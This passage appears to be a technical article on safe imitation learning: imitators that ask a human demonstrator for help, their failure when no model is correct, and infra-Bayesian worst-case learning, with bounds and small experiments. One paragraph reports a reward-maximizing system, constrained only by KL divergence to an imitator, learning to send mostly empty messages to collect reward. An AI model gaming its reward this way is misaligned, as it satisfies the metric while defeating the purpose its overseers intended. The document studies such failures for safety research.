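$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w_\mu}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible acts. The sum runs over all time, so the chance of asking has to go to zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. The bound says little about how soon this happens. With two acts and the numbers above, $s$ is about $5\times10^{31}$. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. They suggest letting the demonstrator make the first choices alone, which usually raises the weight of the true model and so allows a larger α.

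The results about unlikely events rest on one observation. If μ is trusted, the lowest trusted probability for an act can't exceed μ's own. Adding the cases in which the demonstrator chooses, the total probability of act $a$ is at most

$$\mu(a\mid x_{<t}) + \theta_t\,\mu(a\mid x_{<t}) = (1+\theta_t)\,\mu(a\mid x_{<t}).$$

An act that the demonstrator would never take therefore never happens. For other events, the factors $1+\theta_t$ multiply over the steps. Let $p_d$ be the probability of some event within $t$ steps if the demonstrator makes every choice, and $p_i$ the probability that it happens under the imitator while μ stays trusted. If the surroundings and the demonstrator respond in the same way whoever made a choice, then

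$$p_i \le p_d\, \exp\left(\left(\frac{t^2 s}{p_i}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The upper bound on $p_i$ goes to zero as $p_d$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln(1/p_d))^3$. Even with two acts, a prior weight of one half on the truth, α = 0.005 and only 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only if $p_d$ is less than $e^{-21{,}000}$, so in practice the guarantee mainly covers things the demonstrator would never do.

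### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent asks for each feature at random, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. This gives twelve unknown probabilities and $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models, one of which is exactly right. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the agent's usual pattern.

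With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. A client needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator queried the agent for about 4% of recommendations. After 1,000 steps of one run, the trusted models still gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest of these.

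If all the models started with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$ here, so the theorem greatly overstates how much asking is necessary. But the true model was in the class, so the test doesn't show what happens when it isn't.

### When the trusted models agree and are wrong

Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness of their results, along with the need to choose α well. They write that "there will always be mismatch" between a computational model and the real demonstrator, so realizability is often infeasible.

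Suppose the nurse calls a doctor in 95% of emergencies but only 2% of routine cases, and no model distinguishes the two. With enough data, all the trusted models give a call a probability of about 2.1% in every case. Because they agree, the imitator almost never asks the nurse, and it fails to call in about 98% of emergencies, compared with the nurse's 5%. The inequality that protected against unlikely acts no longer holds, because the minimum is no longer taken over a set that includes the nurse's true probability.

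Cohen and colleagues conjecture a weaker result: if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will plausibly cause them rarely too. They leave approximate realizability to later work.

Let ν* be the model that best approximates the demonstrator. As long as ν* stays trusted, the imitator's own probability for any act is at most ν*'s. So the chance that the imitator takes a bad act without asking is at most the sum of ν*'s probabilities for bad acts over the contexts the imitator reaches. These may include contexts the demonstrator would never have reached, where ν* may be less safe.

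However, ν* is not guaranteed to stay trusted. The argument for the true model relied on an expected factor of at most 1, but the expected factor can exceed 1 when no model in the class is true. Suppose two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, with equal prior weights and α = 0.01, and the person says "yes" half the time. If the 0.4 model were true, the theorem would limit its chance of dropping out to 2%. Here it is only the closest model, and it drops out in about one run in six. One of the two models drops out after about 50 questions on average. The imitator then trusts only the other model and never asks again, so it gets no more data that could correct it.

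The conjecture also helps only if the best approximation is safe. Among models that ignore context, the one with the lowest log loss is not safe in emergencies, because it fails to call in an emergency about once in 1,000 cases, while the nurse fails about once in 20,000.

Asking can still improve on passive learning when no model in the class is right. Suppose the class contains the best context-blind model and the cautious model, which is exact in emergencies and assigns calls a probability of 3.7% in routine cases. The two models start with equal weights, and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. The imitator asks in 93% of emergencies and 1.6% of routine cases, so about one question in 18 concerns an emergency. The answers favor the cautious model by about 3 nats per 1,000 cases, and the context-blind model drops out after about 6,000 cases. But when a predictor learns from every case, the evidence favors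 the context-blind model. An imitator that started with a record of 50,000 of the nurse's cases would therefore very probably drop the cautious model before its first choice and never ask.

### New situations and a second optimizer

The opposite problem arises when an imitator has too little evidence to rule anything out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, in an unprecedented situation, a Bayesian imitator with a very broad class of models keeps noticeable probability on simple behavior that the demonstrator would never show. This matters if another system maximizes a reward and is constrained only to stay close to the imitator's forecast in KL divergence, because it can switch to that behavior without moving far from the forecast. In their experiment, a system limited to 20 nats of KL divergence per conversation played a teacher,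 earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and learned to send mostly empty messages.

Using the lowest trusted probability instead of the average would prevent this if the true model stayed trusted. The second system would then have to stay at least as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator, and would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. In practice, a small ensemble of models might stand in for the trusted set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

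### Other reasons to ask

An imitator could ask the person whenever a case is unfamiliar, even if its models agree. It would then ask about the first emergency it met, but after recording ten emergencies it would find them familiar and stop asking. Models that ignore context still couldn't use what the nurse did in those emergencies. Asking about unfamiliar cases therefore helps when data is missing, but not when the models can't represent the answer.

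It can also require many questions, because nearly every new patient might count as unfamiliar if the records describe each case in detail. A looser definition of similarity would reduce the number of questions, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

A system could also use past mistakes to decide when to ask. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2017 driving system by Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho in which a separate predictor estimated the imitator's error, and the system asked for help when the estimate passed a threshold. Such a predictor could learn that the forecasts fail in emergencies even if no model of the nurse accounts for the failures. But the predictor has its own model class, which must at least distinguish emergencies from routine cases.

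*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets a stricter goal for any such method. It scores each act by its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step and multiplies the scores. Multiplying matters because a 99.9% chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe overall. The agent should eventually do almost as well as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

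### A hypothesis for everything else

A designer might also add a catch-all hypothesis for whatever the other models leave out. Bayes' rule can update its weight only if the hypothesis assigns a probability to each act, and it is hard to choose probabilities that work. Suppose it gives calling and not calling even odds in every case. Its log loss per answer from the nurse is then about 0.59 nats higher than the context-blind model's. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, it drops out of the trusted set after about 31 answers, which take about 65 cases to collect because the imitator asks in only 48% of them. If the designer keeps it in the set anyway, the imitator keeps asking at that rate forever.

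A hypothesis that can leave some outcomes unpredicted works better. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, mention earlier work in which hypotheses can output "don't know". To give such a hypothesis a weight, we can fill its gaps with the mixture's forecasts, so that its weight doesn't change where it makes no prediction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* uses this method to show that an idealized predictor learns partial patterns, such as a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the others are arbitrary. Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this pattern.

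An imitator could treat a missing prediction as a lowest probability of zero. If one trusted hypothesis described the nurse's routine cases but made no predictions about emergencies, the imitator would ask in every emergency, which is one question per 1,000 cases. This only works if the designer includes a hypothesis that makes no predictions in the cases where the imitator should ask. A hypothesis that never makes predictions would make the imitator ask every time.

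### Sets of distributions

More generally, a hypothesis can allow a set of distributions, and silence is an extreme case of this. Someone might know that the nurse calls in 1% to 4% of routine cases but know nothing about emergencies. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses such sets for learning and making decisions. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for learning when the truth is outside the class.

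It grew out of a forecasting result in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), which defines an incomplete model as a convex set of distributions over whole sequences. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. Any behavior those models don't describe can be arbitrary, and can even depend on the forecasts, as in Putnam's argument.

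In the proof, forecasts are prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model holds and the forecasts violate it. The market sets prices so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the violations have to fade.

For decisions, each hypothesis $h$ gives a set $h(x)$ of possible outcome distributions for every act $x$. The learner values an act by its expected reward $r$ under the worst distribution in the set. The imagined opponent who picks that distribution has the nickname "Murphy" in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the best value that an act can guarantee is

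$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} \mathbf{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(x,y)].$$

Suppose the loss is 20 for failing to call a doctor for a patient who needs one, 1 for an unnecessary call, and 0.5 for asking the nurse. Under the hypothesis, at most 2% of patients in routine cases need a doctor, so not calling has an expected loss of at most 0.4. This is less than the loss from asking or the worst-case loss from calling, so the learner doesn't call. In an emergency, the hypothesis allows any probability of need from 0 to 1. The worst-case losses are then 20 for not calling, 1 for calling and 0.5 for asking, so the learner asks. Unlike the imitator that asks when models disagree, this learner must be given the losses.

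The learner assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It has prior weights over hypotheses and updates them, so it can learn one that limits the chance of a stroke to a realistic level. It can then plan as people do, without arranging each day around that chance.

A plan that looked best before an observation could look worse after updating if the learner switched to a different worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that the theory avoids this by giving each distribution in a set a scale and an added constant. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the update adds their expected value to the constant instead of discarding it. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

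This differs from building a set out of an ordinary posterior, as Van Oosten and Wang (2026) do in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. Their sets shrink as the posterior concentrates, and would shrink even if it concentrated on a false model, so the paper uses a separate correction for misspecification based on KL divergence.

### What the worst case guarantees

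Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret over $T$ rounds as $T V^*$ minus the learner's expected total reward, where $V^*$ is the reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. This differs from regret against the best model in hindsight. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favorable of them guarantees, or better. One of their examples is a household robot, for which fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects well but only sets of distributions can describe people.

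How fast a learner can improve depends on the class. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) shows this for the simpler task of predicting labels when a hypothesis can allow more than one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds always either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt N$, or grows like $N$.

Regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ are common in this field, but they guarantee little about rare events. If one mistake can add 20 to the regret, a bound of $20\sqrt T$ allows $\sqrt T$ such mistakes. Over a million cases that is 1,000 mistakes, the same as the number of emergencies the nurse would see.

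At least one hypothesis must still be true. If every hypothesis limits the nurse's call rate to between 1% and 4%, even in emergencies, the learner will be as wrong as before. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but it guarantees only the value of the safest act. The guarantee is useful to the extent that someone can write down a constraint that is true and informative, which is much easier than writing an exact model of a person.

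Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and tested it on choices between two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that usually paid better also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent assigned them a prior probability of 1%, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior also had a rate of 4%.

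When 99% of worlds were safe, caution gave the infra-Bayesian agent a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In both experiments the agents' hypotheses included the true world, so the results show the value of not relying on a bad prior but don't test what happens when every hypothesis is false.

### Whether a computer can run it

Neither Kosoy's forecasting theorem nor Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds account for computing time. Kosoy and Pathak give the first fast learner for a special case where acts and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the act to the average outcome. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes observed so far. It favors acts with a high worst-case reward, treating outcomes outside the ellipsoid as increasingly unlikely, and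 enlarges the ellipsoid when the observed averages fall too far outside. It runs in polynomial time with regret of about $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. A simplex is the natural shape for predicting which of several options a person will choose. In these cases, finding the best act is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best act is easy but learning is still hard.

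A standard method for adversarial problems is fast when there are only a few acts to compare. But an imitator needs a rule that picks an act in every context, and 20 contexts with two acts each already allow over a million such rules. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and they leave large hypothesis classes and sequences of dependent decisions to future work.
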